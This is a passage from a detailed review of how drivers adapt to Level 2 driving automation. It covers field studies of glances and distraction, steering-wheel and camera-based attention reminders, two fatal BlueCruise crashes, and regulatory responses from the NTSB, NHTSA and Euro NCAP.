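Group C's drivers used Pilot Assist far more, which may be the most important difference. Their footage with the system on averages two hours per driver in the first two weeks, compared with 16 and 18 minutes per driver for groups A and B over the whole trial. These figures understate everyone's use because the analysis left out other roads, slow traffic and dark footage, but the contrast is probably real. If learning depends on hours of use rather than time since the start of the trial, group C could have passed through a cautious stage in its first few days, and comparing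 one fortnight with the next would have missed it. Reagan and colleagues similarly suggest in the 2025 version that people who drive a lot on roads where the system works well may take up other tasks sooner.

The results also depend on which drivers kept using the system. Group B's footage with Pilot Assist on fell from 2.4 hours in the first fortnight to 0.6 hours in the second. If wary drivers watched the road closely while trying it and then gave it up, most of the later footage would come from drivers who liked it. The group could then look away more on average even if no single driver changed.

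### Counting hours of use

*Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2) Using Existing Naturalistic Driving Data* (Klauer, Han and colleagues, 2023) measured experience in hours of use. Sheila Klauer, who also led the 100-Car analysis of crash risk, and her colleagues selected the 82 borrowers from the federal field trial who had used the full system for more than three hours. They divided each person's experience into three phases: under 3 hours of use, 3 to 8 hours, and over 8 hours. Coders then compared matched samples with the system on and with it available but off.

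The outcome was the share of samples with a "high-risk" task, such as texting, that earlier research had linked to crashes in manual driving. High-risk tasks became more common from phase to phase when the system was on, and less common when it was off. This interaction was statistically reliable (p = 0.005). Klauer and Fincannon's slides, *Exploring Driver Adaptation to L2 System Features*, report that neither the system nor the amount of experience made a reliable difference when averaged over all three phases. That may partly explain why Russell and colleagues found so little change in the same trial. An average over the four weeks would hide the difference if new users held back from high-risk tasks and practised users did not.

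The result fits the idea that drivers come to rely on the system. But high-risk tasks also became rarer with the system off, so drivers may have shifted their texting from manual to assisted driving without texting more overall. There is also a selection problem, because only heavy users of the system could reach the third phase.

Klauer and colleagues did code glances, and found that off-road glances lasted longer with the system on, both among the borrowers and among 33 owners included for comparison. They plotted total eyes-off-road time, mean glance, longest glance and number of glances for each phase, but reported no test of whether any of these changed with experience.

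The speed results suggest that some learning happens early. Borrowers chose higher speeds with the system on, and those speeds rose from the first phase to the second but not from the second to the third.

There is better evidence about where drivers look during the first three hours of use. Antin, Klauer and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Driver Distraction in Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation*, compared the same 82 borrowers, aged 25 to 54, with 14 people aged 70 to 79 who had borrowed similar cars for six weeks. They counted glances at mirrors, side windows and instruments as on-road, and left out samples in which the driver never looked away. With both age groups combined, the mean and longest off-road glances were significantly longer with the system on (p = 0.003 for each). The number of glances did not differ, and the rise in total eyes-off-road time was not significant (p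 = 0.083). So drivers who had never driven that model before were already taking longer looks away within three hours of use.

The older drivers looked away less often and for less time than the middle-aged ones, with the system on or off. Looks to the sides counted as on-road, so the difference lies mostly in looks around the cabin rather than in the reduced checking to the sides that older drivers sometimes show at junctions. Location may explain part of the difference, since the older group lived in and around Blacksburg, a largely suburban and rural area, while the middle-aged group commuted around Washington.

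Antin and colleagues had hoped to follow the older drivers' behaviour over time but could not, because none of the 14 used the system for more than three hours in six weeks.

### One day a week without the system

If drivers look away more after weeks of using the system, that means little unless we know what the same drivers would have done without it. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in a field trial, *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*. They lent each of 30 people with no experience of Level 2 systems one of five cars (two Tesla models, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan) for six to eight weeks of commuting around Salt Lake City. Once a week, on a random day, the researchers told the driver to leave the system off.

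They then coded that day and one ordinary day from the same week with similar weather. This gave three kinds of driving to compare:

- driving with the system on
- manual driving by choice, on a day when the driver could have used the system
- manual driving by instruction

Coders went through each video twice. The first time, they taped over the car's status icons on the monitor so they would not know whether the system was on while they coded the driver's behaviour. Across 297 hours of video, they coded tasks such as texting, calling and using the navigation, as well as fidgeting and signs of sleepiness, but not glances.

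Drivers did more visual-manual tasks and used smartphones more with each week of the trial (p < 0.001 for both), and the increases were similar in all three kinds of driving. (For all tasks together, Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.031 for a difference in trend, but their F value of 1.18 corresponds to about 0.31.) Drivers seem to have become more relaxed about using their phones in a borrowed car with cameras in it, whether or not the car was steering.

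Texting was especially rare in the first week and fairly steady after that, so the upward trend may be mostly due to drivers being unusually careful that week. Earlier work suggested that people stop behaving differently for cameras within an hour, but they may take longer when it comes to something they know they should not do, such as texting.

The system's apparent effect also depends on which manual driving it is compared with. Drivers did more non-driving tasks and texted more with the system on than when they chose to drive manually. Compared with the weekly day when they were told to drive manually, only listening to the radio was reliably more common. This is likely because drivers switched the system off in heavy traffic and other poor conditions, when they would have put their phones down anyway. The instructed days included both good and poor conditions, while drivers mostly used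 the system in good ones. That difference should make texting look more common with the system on, so the lack of a clear increase is some evidence that the system itself did not lead to more texting, though a study of 30 drivers could have missed a modest effect.

In reports published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, these drivers said they took up more unrelated activities over time. The video is consistent with this, but suggests that they would have done so even without the automation.

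Among drivers who received any warnings from the car, the warnings became more frequent over the weeks (p = 0.002), and this trend was specific to the system. All but one of the 30 drivers had cars that monitor attention through the steering wheel, so the increase is better evidence that drivers relaxed their hands than that they looked away more.

In the Volvo trial, drivers always chose when to drive manually, so its comparisons between Pilot Assist and manual driving, such as group C's 2.25, may partly reflect differences between easy and difficult traffic. The comparison between earlier and later weeks of Pilot Assist is less affected, but Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that some of that rise also comes from getting used to the car.

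### From four weeks to years

Some of the change in glances appears at once. The borrowers in Antin and colleagues' analysis took longer looks away from the road within their first three hours, which is hard to explain if drivers must first build up trust over weeks. There is moderate evidence that drivers also gradually take on more tasks unrelated to driving. The strongest comes from Klauer and colleagues, who studied 82 people and found that such tasks increased in assisted driving but decreased in manual driving. Groups A and B in the Volvo trial also showed an increase, but from very little footage, and Cooper and colleagues found no difference between the trends in assisted and manual driving. None of these trials reliably tests whether off-road glances increase gradually.

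It is still unclear whether the pace depends on the system. The Volvo updates came close to a natural experiment, but the training and recruitment changed too. Cooper and colleagues assigned people to five different cars according to which was free, but each car had only one to nine drivers, so they analysed the cars together. A proper test would randomly assign new users to different systems and give them all the same training.

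Stapel and colleagues compared the first three weeks of Level 2 use with later periods up to week 12 and found no consistent change in how widely drivers turned their heads while the system was on. Drivers' use of the full system also changed little. This is weak evidence that where drivers look stays stable, because head position is a poor guide to gaze and only nine people contributed data.

The trends from these trials can't be extrapolated far. In group A, a driver's odds of being busy with a task grew by a factor of 3.28 from the first fortnight to the second. If the odds kept growing at that rate, a driver who started out busy 5.7% of the time would be busy 17% of the time in the second fortnight, 39% in the third, 68% in the fourth and more than 85% in the fifth. The rise has to level off, and four weeks of data are not enough to show where. Group C levelled off at about a third of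 the time, but it consisted of nine people who drove on highways a great deal.

The studies also cover few hours of use by an owner's standards. The last phase in Klauer and colleagues' study starts at eight hours, which someone who uses the system for half an hour each working day passes in just over three weeks. In a year, that driver reaches more than a hundred hours. In that time, the driver may have a fright when the car misses something and become more careful. The system will probably change too, as Pilot Assist did twice in about 13 months. Comparing owners with borrowers does not isolate the effect of longer use, because the owners chose their cars and may differ from borrowers in other ways.

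To measure how years of use affect where drivers look, researchers would have to film the same people from their first drive in a new car, code their glances, and occasionally ask them to drive without the system, as Cooper and colleagues did. Virginia Tech and the AAA Foundation are analysing recordings of up to 18 months, which is long enough for part of this. The recordings can show learning only if they include drivers' first weeks with the system.

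## Do steering-wheel reminders bring the eyes back to the road?

Drivers get used to a Level 2 system's warnings as they get used to the system itself. Most cars with these systems remind the driver to pay attention when their sensors suggest that the driver has stopped supervising. In the Teslas discussed here, Autopilot based its reminders on the driver's hands.

### What the steering wheel can measure

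When Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, turns the wheel, a hand on the rim resists slightly, and a sensor registers that resistance as torque, or turning force. According to Tesla's owner's manual for the Model 3, the system also accepts a turn by the driver that is too light to take back the steering. If the sensor registers neither for a certain time, the warnings begin.

A driver can touch the wheel without producing enough torque for the car to detect. In January 2018, a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California, at 31 mph. The driver had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and told investigators that he had kept a hand on the wheel. According to NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the car had detected torque for only 78 seconds in 29 minutes of Autopilot use. His account could still be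 true, because he said that he usually touched the bottom of the wheel lightly, and a hand hanging there pulls straight down, which hardly turns the wheel.

Even when the sensor detects a hand, the driver may be looking elsewhere. Shutko and colleagues studied 16 Tesla owners and found no relation between having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. Some owners held the wheel most of the time, and others rarely did. A study this small could miss a modest link, but it should have revealed a strong one.

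Crash records also show that a hand on the wheel doesn't guarantee that the driver will respond to a hazard. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. All eleven cars with more detailed data had recorded hands on the wheel before impact, yet none of their drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before it. Nine of the eleven cars either gave their first reminder in the last minute before impact or gave none at all.

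NHTSA's later review, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), concluded that drivers had crashed despite meeting Tesla's criteria for being engaged in driving. The crash records show that a driver can satisfy the steering-wheel sensor and still fail to respond to a hazard in plain view. They can't be used to estimate how often inattentive drivers meet the criteria without crashing, because they leave out drivers who looked up in time. Some drivers who failed to brake may also have been looking at the road.

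### How the warnings escalated

Early versions of Autopilot allowed long periods without torque on the steering wheel before warning the driver. In the car that crashed near Williston in 2016, the first warning came after one to five minutes without torque at speeds above 45 mph, and usually didn't come at all at lower speeds. The NTSB found that the car detected torque for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes the driver used Autopilot on that trip. The car displayed seven warnings, and he responded to each before the second chime.

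Tesla shortened the wait that September. By the time of the Culver City crash, a driver on a divided highway above 45 mph got a visual warning after two minutes without torque on the steering wheel, or three minutes if following another car. Chimes followed 15, 25 and 30 seconds after the visual warning, and at the third the car began to slow to a stop. With no car ahead, a car traveling at 65 mph would have covered about 2.7 miles by then. Below 25 mph, the first warning came only after ten minutes, so the Culver City driver got none in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds before the crash, although the car detected no torque in that time. The NTSB's Williston report describes a United Nations rule, then about to take effect, that required a warning after 15 seconds and a controlled switch-off after a minute.

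The best evidence on what drivers do when they get reminders comes from Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, a study by IIHS and MIT. It used 2020 Tesla Model 3s, which give all their visual warnings on the central touchscreen. These cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it for monitoring. The warnings had four stages:

| Stage | On the central display | Sound | Action by the car |
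|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a message asking for a slight turning force, and a flashing blue light | None | None |
| 2 | The icon turns red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | None |
| 3 | As in stage 2, with the light flashing faster still | Two short tones | None |
| 4 | Large red icon in the centre of the display | Continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive |

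The first stage lasted up to about 15 seconds and the second up to about 10. Autopilot sometimes moved to the next stage sooner or skipped stages, depending on the road and what the driver was doing. Tesla does not publish the exact rules.

### 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles

MIT lent the cars to 14 people, 12 of them men, for a month each. None had used a Level 2 system before, and each got half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, roughly one every three miles. The number of reminders per driver varied widely, with an average of 276 and a standard deviation of 381, so a few people supplied much of the data.

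Of these reminders, 3,786 ended at the first stage, after about three seconds on average, and the other 72 escalated. Coders recorded the driver's hands, eyes and activities frame by frame, from ten seconds before each reminder began to ten seconds after it ended.

A first-stage reminder did not bring drivers' eyes back to the road. Where coders could see the eyes, about two-thirds of the time, drivers looked less at the road while the reminder was showing:

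| Where drivers looked (first-stage reminders) | 10 seconds before | During the reminder | 10 seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road ahead, mirrors and side windows | 77% | 56% | 74% |
| Central display | 12% | 32% | about 17%* |
| Down or over the shoulder | 11% | 12% | 9% |

(* The remainder after the other two shares.)

Drivers looked at the display because the warning appeared there. This probably does little direct harm, since a drop of 21 percentage points over a three-second reminder means about 0.6 seconds less looking at the road. The lack of improvement afterwards matters more. Drivers looked down or over the shoulder slightly less after the reminder than before it, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

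The reminders also had limited room to improve where drivers looked, because missing torque on the steering wheel triggered them whether or not the driver was looking away. In 52% of first-stage reminders for which coders could see the hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. Many of these drivers were probably watching the road too. If a driver is already watching the road, a reminder can only draw their eyes away from it, towards the screen.

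The 72 escalated reminders are a better test because these drivers had more to correct. In the ten seconds before the first warning, they were doing things unrelated to driving 49% of the time, compared with 26% before reminders that did not escalate. They looked at the road 62% of the time before the warnings, 45% during them and 50% afterwards. There is no sign here that stronger warnings restored attention to the road, but coders could see the drivers' eyes in only 30 of these sequences, and none of the changes was statistically reliable.

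Drivers usually responded soon after the first tone. In the sequences that escalated, the silent first stage lasted 13 seconds on average. The second stage, which introduced the tone, lasted three seconds on average, and 56 of the 69 sequences that reached it ended there. This makes sense because a driver looking at a phone in their lap can hear a tone but may not see a light on the dashboard. However, an input at the controls, usually a nudge of the wheel, was enough to end the warning, and the driver could then go back to the phone.

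### What did the drivers learn?

In a statement to Fortune (2019), Tesla defended its approach by saying that the car repeatedly reminds drivers to stay attentive and blocks Autopilot when they ignore the warnings. If that works, drivers should respond better as they gain experience, and by one measure they did:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
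| Escalated reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Share of all reminders that escalated | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The rate of escalated reminders fell by 64%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 23% to 83%, because there were only 38 escalations in the first week and 9 in the fourth. The rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26% (15% to 38%). (The rates per 1,000 miles come from a statistical model that allows for differences between drivers. Dividing all 72 escalations by the total mileage gives 5.9, higher than the model's figure for any week, because a few drivers had so many.)

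Mueller and colleagues interpret this as a success for the reminders. Within about a week, drivers had learned to respond before the warnings became unpleasant, and long lapses became rarer. The fall in escalations is hard to explain any other way, because drivers were getting more reminders and letting go of the wheel more over the same period.

Judging by the same figures, drivers seem to have learned how much inattention the system would tolerate. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time they had their hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1, and the share they spent on things unrelated to driving was 9 points higher. After a reminder ended, those who let go of the wheel again did so about a second sooner in week 4. The researchers call the gaps between warnings "windows of opportunity". In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by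 partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, argues that drivers will nudge the wheel if they learn from the car that this counts as paying attention.

The change in where drivers' hands were supports this second reading more strongly than the 26% rise does. If 80% of first-week reminders began with a hand on the wheel, then about 52 reminders per 1,000 miles went to drivers who had let go. By the fourth week, that figure had more than tripled, to about 189. Reminders to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142 per 1,000 miles. These estimates are rough because they combine modelled rates with raw percentages. They suggest that many early reminders went to people who were holding the wheel but had not learned how much force the sensor needed, while most later ones went to people who had taken their hands off.

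When both hands were off the wheel, drivers took about as long to put one back in the fourth week (2.81 seconds) as in the first (2.77 seconds). First-stage reminders may have become shorter because drivers who already had a hand on the wheel learned to nudge it sooner.

The drivers seem to have learned that the first-stage reminder was silent and had no consequences, so they could wait for it before touching the wheel. If they had instead learned to touch the wheel just before the reminder was due, first-stage reminders would have become less common, but they became more common.

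The two readings are compatible. The reminders changed behaviour, but drivers learned to respond to the reminders, which is only loosely related to watching the road.

### Did they look away more by the fourth week?

Around first-stage reminders, drivers spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking down or over the shoulder in week 4 than in week 1 (95% confidence interval 7 to 11). This is the study's main evidence that they looked away more as they learned how the reminders worked. But time looking at the central display fell by 8 points (6 to 10), so if the display counts as off-road, total eyes-off-road time stayed about the same.

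The change may still be for the worse. New drivers have good reasons to look at the screen, such as finding the controls or checking whether Autopilot is on, so fewer looks at it could mean that they had learned the car. More looks down are harder to justify, because drivers who look down are often looking at a phone. However, coders could not reliably tell whether a driver was reading the speed or choosing music, so some of the earlier screen glances may have been distraction too.

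The study has no comparison with manual driving or with Autopilot without reminders. The drivers were new to both the car and the system, and the researchers say they could not separate the effects of getting used to each. Some of the rise in other activities around Autopilot's reminders could come from getting used to a borrowed car, as in Cooper and colleagues' trial. The cars also ran 12 software versions during the study, and the researchers did not examine whether the updates mattered.

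The main limitation is that the coders looked only at the time around reminders. At an assumed average of 60 mph, 1,000 miles take nearly 17 hours. There were 331 reminders in that distance, each adding about 23 seconds of coded time, so the sample covers at most about two hours, or an eighth of the driving. A driver who keeps enough force on the wheel while reading a phone never triggers a reminder, so that behavior doesn't enter the sample. The 9-point rise could therefore overstate or understate how much more these people looked away over whole trips.

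### Sixteen lockouts, twelve from one driver

Four of the 14 drivers had a total of 16 lockouts, though the researchers had expected few or none. One driver had 12, another had two, and the other two had one each. The number fell from nine in the first week to four, then two, then one.

Mueller and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that lockouts deter misuse, especially among people prone to it. That is plausible, since drivers who like using Autopilot would want to avoid losing it for the rest of a trip. But the trend depends mostly on one person, and the study had no comparison group without lockouts. The 12 lockouts can also be read as evidence that the penalty was slow to work on the driver who most needed it.

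Some of the drivers may not have understood the lockouts. After Autopilot locked them out, three of the four tried to switch it back on during the same drive, two of them within two seconds. In eight of the nine lockout sequences where coders could see the hands, the driver had been touching the wheel when the first warning appeared. These drivers may have thought that touching the wheel was enough, or been too busy with something else to notice a silent warning light.

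The researchers suggest that reminders might leave less opportunity for distraction if they started earlier, escalated faster and accounted for how often a driver had already triggered them. They have not tested this. With a torque sensor, earlier reminders would also reach more drivers who are holding the wheel and watching the road, and each reminder would give them a reason to look at the screen.

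## What changes when a camera watches the driver's eyes?

A driver can satisfy a steering-wheel torque sensor while reading a phone. A camera aimed at the driver's face can track where the driver is looking, which is a better measure of supervision, and carmakers that fit one can allow hands-free driving. General Motors' Super Cruise was one of the first systems to combine the two, and Ford later added BlueCruise. Tesla's Autopilot has used a driver-facing camera since 2021, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, but still requires hands on the wheel.

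### From a face to a warning

The software in these cars does much the same job as an eye tracker in a research car. Super Cruise relies on the direction of the head, so it could miss a driver who looks down without moving their head. BlueCruise also tracks the eyes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains how BlueCruise monitors drivers in detail, because the investigators recovered the monitoring data from two crashed Ford Mustang Mach-Es.

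In those cars, a camera on the steering column films the driver, and software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument cluster, the centre console, a side window or a footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive. A timer runs while the driver looks anywhere else:

1. After five seconds, a warning appears in the instrument cluster. A chime accompanies it unless the driver is looking at the cluster already.
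2. A driver who keeps looking at the cluster gets the chime three seconds later.
3. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning that the driver can feel.
4. Finally the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

At 70 mph, the car travels about 155 metres before the first warning. A 0.2-second look at the windscreen resets the timer.

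Ford's slides *BlueCruise* (Cunningham, 2024) present the hands-free mode as ordinary ACC and lane centring plus a gaze camera, for use on selected stretches of motorway. In the Mach-E it works up to 80 mph. Elsewhere the driver can use a hands-required mode, which checks both gaze and steering torque and gives its first hands warning after 15 seconds. According to *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI*, European rules required hands on the wheel in all Level 2 cars until 2022, and BMW won approval for a hands-free system in Germany in 2023.

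This arrangement could either increase or reduce how much drivers look away from the road. Warnings may discourage looking away, but having both hands free also makes it easier to hold a phone.

### When Super Cruise switches itself off

The most detailed road data on glances with a camera-monitored system come from an MIT study, *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2023). Fourteen people each borrowed a Cadillac CT6 for a month between April 2018 and May 2019. Nine were men, and the average age was 42. They drove 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, and the system disengaged by itself 265 times, about once every 21 miles. One driver had 52 of these disengagements, and at least one had none.

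The researchers counted any prompt from Super Cruise for the driver to take over immediately. The cause might be a failed sensor, roadworks, or the driver accelerating beyond the limits of the ACC. Few of these were emergencies. In 89% of the 187 cases they analysed, only the steering assistance ended and ACC kept controlling the speed. The car also kept steering until the driver took over.

Coders classified the drivers' glances frame by frame for ten seconds on either side. Over the five seconds nearest the disengagement, the averages were:

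| Where drivers looked | 5 seconds before | 5 seconds after |
|---|---|---|
| Road (anywhere through the windscreen) | 83% | 68% |
| Instrument cluster or steering wheel | 8% | 27% |
| Down or at the centre screen | 5% | 2% |

Drivers looked at the road for about 0.75 seconds less in the five seconds after the system prompted them to steer. By contrast, Tesla owners in MIT's study looked at the road more after switching Autopilot off themselves. Unlike those owners, a driver whose car has just stopped steering may not know why they need to take over.

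### What a mean would hide

The average look at the road became two seconds shorter after the disengagement. That could mean that every look shrank a little or that the longest ones disappeared, and the two would affect supervision differently. Gershon and colleagues therefore modelled three points in the distribution of glance lengths instead of its mean:

| Length of looks at the road | Before | After |
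|---|---|---|
| 15th percentile | 0.50 s | 0.43 s |
| Median | 2.02 s | 1.45 s |
| 85th percentile | 6.63 s | 1.77 s |

The 85th percentile is the length that 85% of looks fall below. To estimate it, the model searches for the value *q* that makes the following sum as small as possible over all glance lengths *d*:

Σ *w* × |*d* − *q*|, with *w* = 0.85 if *d* is longer than *q*, and 0.15 if it is shorter

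A small increase in *q* lowers the penalty for each longer glance by 0.85 per unit of increase and raises the penalty for each shorter one by 0.15. These effects balance when 85% of the glances are shorter than *q*. For the median, both weights are 0.5. Like the Autopilot model, the fitted model also includes a separate term for each driver.

Drivers' long looks at the road disappeared after the disengagement. Before it, they often watched the road for six seconds or more at a time. Afterwards, about 85% of their looks lasted less than 1.8 seconds. Half of the earlier looks had lasted about two seconds or less, so they could not all have become two seconds shorter.

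The drop in the 85th percentile was statistically reliable (p < 0.001), but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for that percentile runs from 2.06 to 11.2 seconds before the disengagement and from 0 to 3.67 seconds after it. The change in the median was not statistically reliable. Drivers looked away more often, mostly at the instruments, but the length of their off-road glances did not change reliably at any of the three points.

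### Were the drivers looking for an explanation?

Gershon and colleagues interpret the pattern as drivers checking why the system had disengaged or whether it was still on. The order of the glances supports this interpretation. Gaze shifts from the road to the instruments rose from 262 to 412, and shifts back rose from 156 to 503. Shifts from the road down or to the centre screen fell from 99 to 54. Drivers seem to have stopped whatever else they were doing and looked back and forth between the road and the instruments to find out what had happened.

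Those counts are odd. Drivers seldom looked at the instruments just before the disengagement, so they can hardly have looked from the road to the instruments 106 more times than they looked back. The most likely reason is that the analysis counted a glance made just after the disengagement as "before" if the preceding look at the road had begun before the disengagement. If so, glances from the road to the instruments increased by much more than the reported 57%.

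A search for information is only one possible explanation for these glances. A visual warning near the instruments would draw drivers' eyes even if they wanted no explanation, just as Autopilot's reminders drew eyes to the central display. Coders also put the steering wheel and the instruments in one category, so some drivers may have been looking at the wheel they were about to take. Comparing takeovers with different causes would help separate these possibilities, because a driver who can see roadworks ahead has less need to look for information than one whose car stops steering on an ordinary stretch of road. The study did not analyse glances by cause.

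The drivers' hands responded faster than their eyes. Before the disengagement, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time, and this soon fell to 21%. The hands settled in 1.5 seconds, but looks at the road took 6.1 seconds to begin recovering, according to the journal version, *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*. At 70 mph, a car covers about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds. Drivers who had a hand on the wheel when the request came took over steering in 1.8 seconds on average, compared with 2.4 seconds for those who did not. A gaze camera does not remove this 0.6-second delay in hands-free driving, though the delay matters less while the car is still steering.

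A clearer display might shorten the search, because drivers who could see the reason at a glance would have less need to keep looking back. The researchers did not test other designs.

### Do drivers with a camera look away less?

The closest available comparison is between two MIT studies with similar designs, one of Super Cruise and one of Autopilot's steering-wheel reminders. The studies had the same number of drivers, lent them cars for the same length of time and gave them the same amount of training. Drivers looked at the road, mirrors or side windows 77% of the time before a first-stage Autopilot reminder and about 87% of the time before a Super Cruise disengagement.

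Part of this gap comes from the cars' layout. The Tesla Model 3 shows the speed on its centre screen, where its drivers looked 12% of the time. But even if all those looks were speed checks, the Tesla drivers spent another 11% of the time looking down or over the shoulder, while the Cadillac drivers spent 5% looking down or at the centre screen.

The difference can't be attributed to the camera, because the two sets of video show different kinds of moments. Some drivers get a torque reminder because they have let go of the wheel to pick up a phone, whereas a Super Cruise disengagement usually has more to do with the road or the sensors. Also, neither study reports where the same people looked when driving manually.

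Owners' accounts give no sign that cameras have solved the problem of drivers looking away. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed 200 regular users of Super Cruise, 202 of Autopilot and 202 of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things while driving with the system on than without it. Super Cruise and Autopilot users were especially likely to report activities that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, so combining the two kinds of activity may overstate how often its users look away. Drivers may also misreport where they look.

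Differences in how systems respond to driver steering complicate comparisons between brands. BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centring the car, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Alexandra Mueller, who led the institute's survey of 1,260 owners, suggests that drivers may be less willing to steer if they have to reactivate the system every time. Steering design can therefore discourage driver involvement in a system with a camera, or encourage it in one with a torque sensor.

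*Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* reports that hands-free driving did not impair visual attention in a research project funded by the German car industry, which compared hands-free with hands-on systems in surveys, simulators and field tests. This result doesn't show that a camera makes drivers look at the road more than a torque sensor would.

No road study covered here fairly compares camera monitoring with steering-wheel monitoring. Cooper and colleagues had only one driver whose car did not monitor attention through the steering wheel. A fair test would give the same people the same car and randomly vary the monitoring from week to week, with some manual driving for comparison. Tesla's change of software also allows a more modest test, which would repeat MIT's study of Autopilot reminders with camera monitoring, the same training and similar roads.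 This would be much closer to a fair test than comparing a Tesla with a Cadillac.

### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise on

On 24 February 2024, a Mustang Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed its driver. The car's monitoring software had recorded where the Ford driver looked in the last five seconds, in steps of 0.2 seconds:

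| Where the driver looked, in order | Duration |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Centre screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

Each look at the screen lasted less than two seconds, but together they took up four of the five seconds. The software classified the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because each brief look at the road reset the timer. Under that rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and back at the road for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking away without ever getting a warning.

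The car had warned this driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds straight. He must have looked up after the second warning, since the record shows him looking at the road during the last five seconds, but he was soon looking mainly at the screen again. A driver can therefore satisfy a camera reminder with a short look at the road and then look away again, much as a driver can satisfy a steering-wheel reminder by nudging the wheel. The driver had told police that he was following directions to a charging station, so he may have been reading the map without thinking about the timer.

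The NTSB estimates that he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. That seems slightly too high, because the look that caused the first warning began at least 34 seconds before the crash and only about a second of it falls within the last 30. The known total is closer to 10 to 13 seconds, although he may have looked away at other times too.

The second crash, in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, involved a different weakness. Another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at 72 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and two people died. The monitoring software recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but an image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. She was also impaired by alcohol, which is another possible reason she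 did not respond.

The investigators put a test driver in the same position in a similar car. When he looked at a phone held above the wheel, either upright or sideways, the software classified his gaze as through the windscreen. It correctly classified looks at a point just below the windscreen as off the road. The software estimated gaze direction well enough, but it could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road because both lay in the same direction.

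The two crashes show that a monitoring system can classify a driver as attentive when the driver is mostly looking at a screen, and that even an accurate gaze direction does not identify what the driver is looking at. They do not show how often either problem occurs, or whether a torque sensor would have done better. NTSB still considers Ford's use of both gaze and torque an improvement on torque alone.

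### What investigators and regulators have done

In 2017, the NTSB asked six carmakers that relied on torque alone to find a better way of checking whether drivers were supervising. In its March 2026 report, it asked NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short looks away, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and times its warnings to keep looks away short. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars. The NTSB investigates crashes and can only make recommendations, so any American requirement has to come from NHTSA. NHTSA told the NTSB in July 2025 that it could develop performance standards by itself, and it presented early research results that November, but it had made no regulatory progress on the standards by the time of the report.

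European requirements are stricter. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, sets further conditions for its top scores:

| | BlueCruise in the crashed cars | Euro NCAP's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
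| Repeated short looks away | Not added up | Detected at a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Counted as looking at the road | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver is known to have looked away from the road for a total of 10 to 13 seconds. That would have reached the Euro NCAP limit for repeated looks away, unless he looked back at the road for two full seconds in between. An extra warning might have helped, though the two he received had no lasting effect.

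NHTSA has been investigating BlueCruise since April 2024. In June 2025, it asked Ford for more information and said it knew of four frontal collisions, two of them fatal (NHTSA, 2025). It does not appear to have announced an outcome by December 2026. In September 2026, NHTSA also opened an investigation of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people, according to Lambert (2026) in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*.

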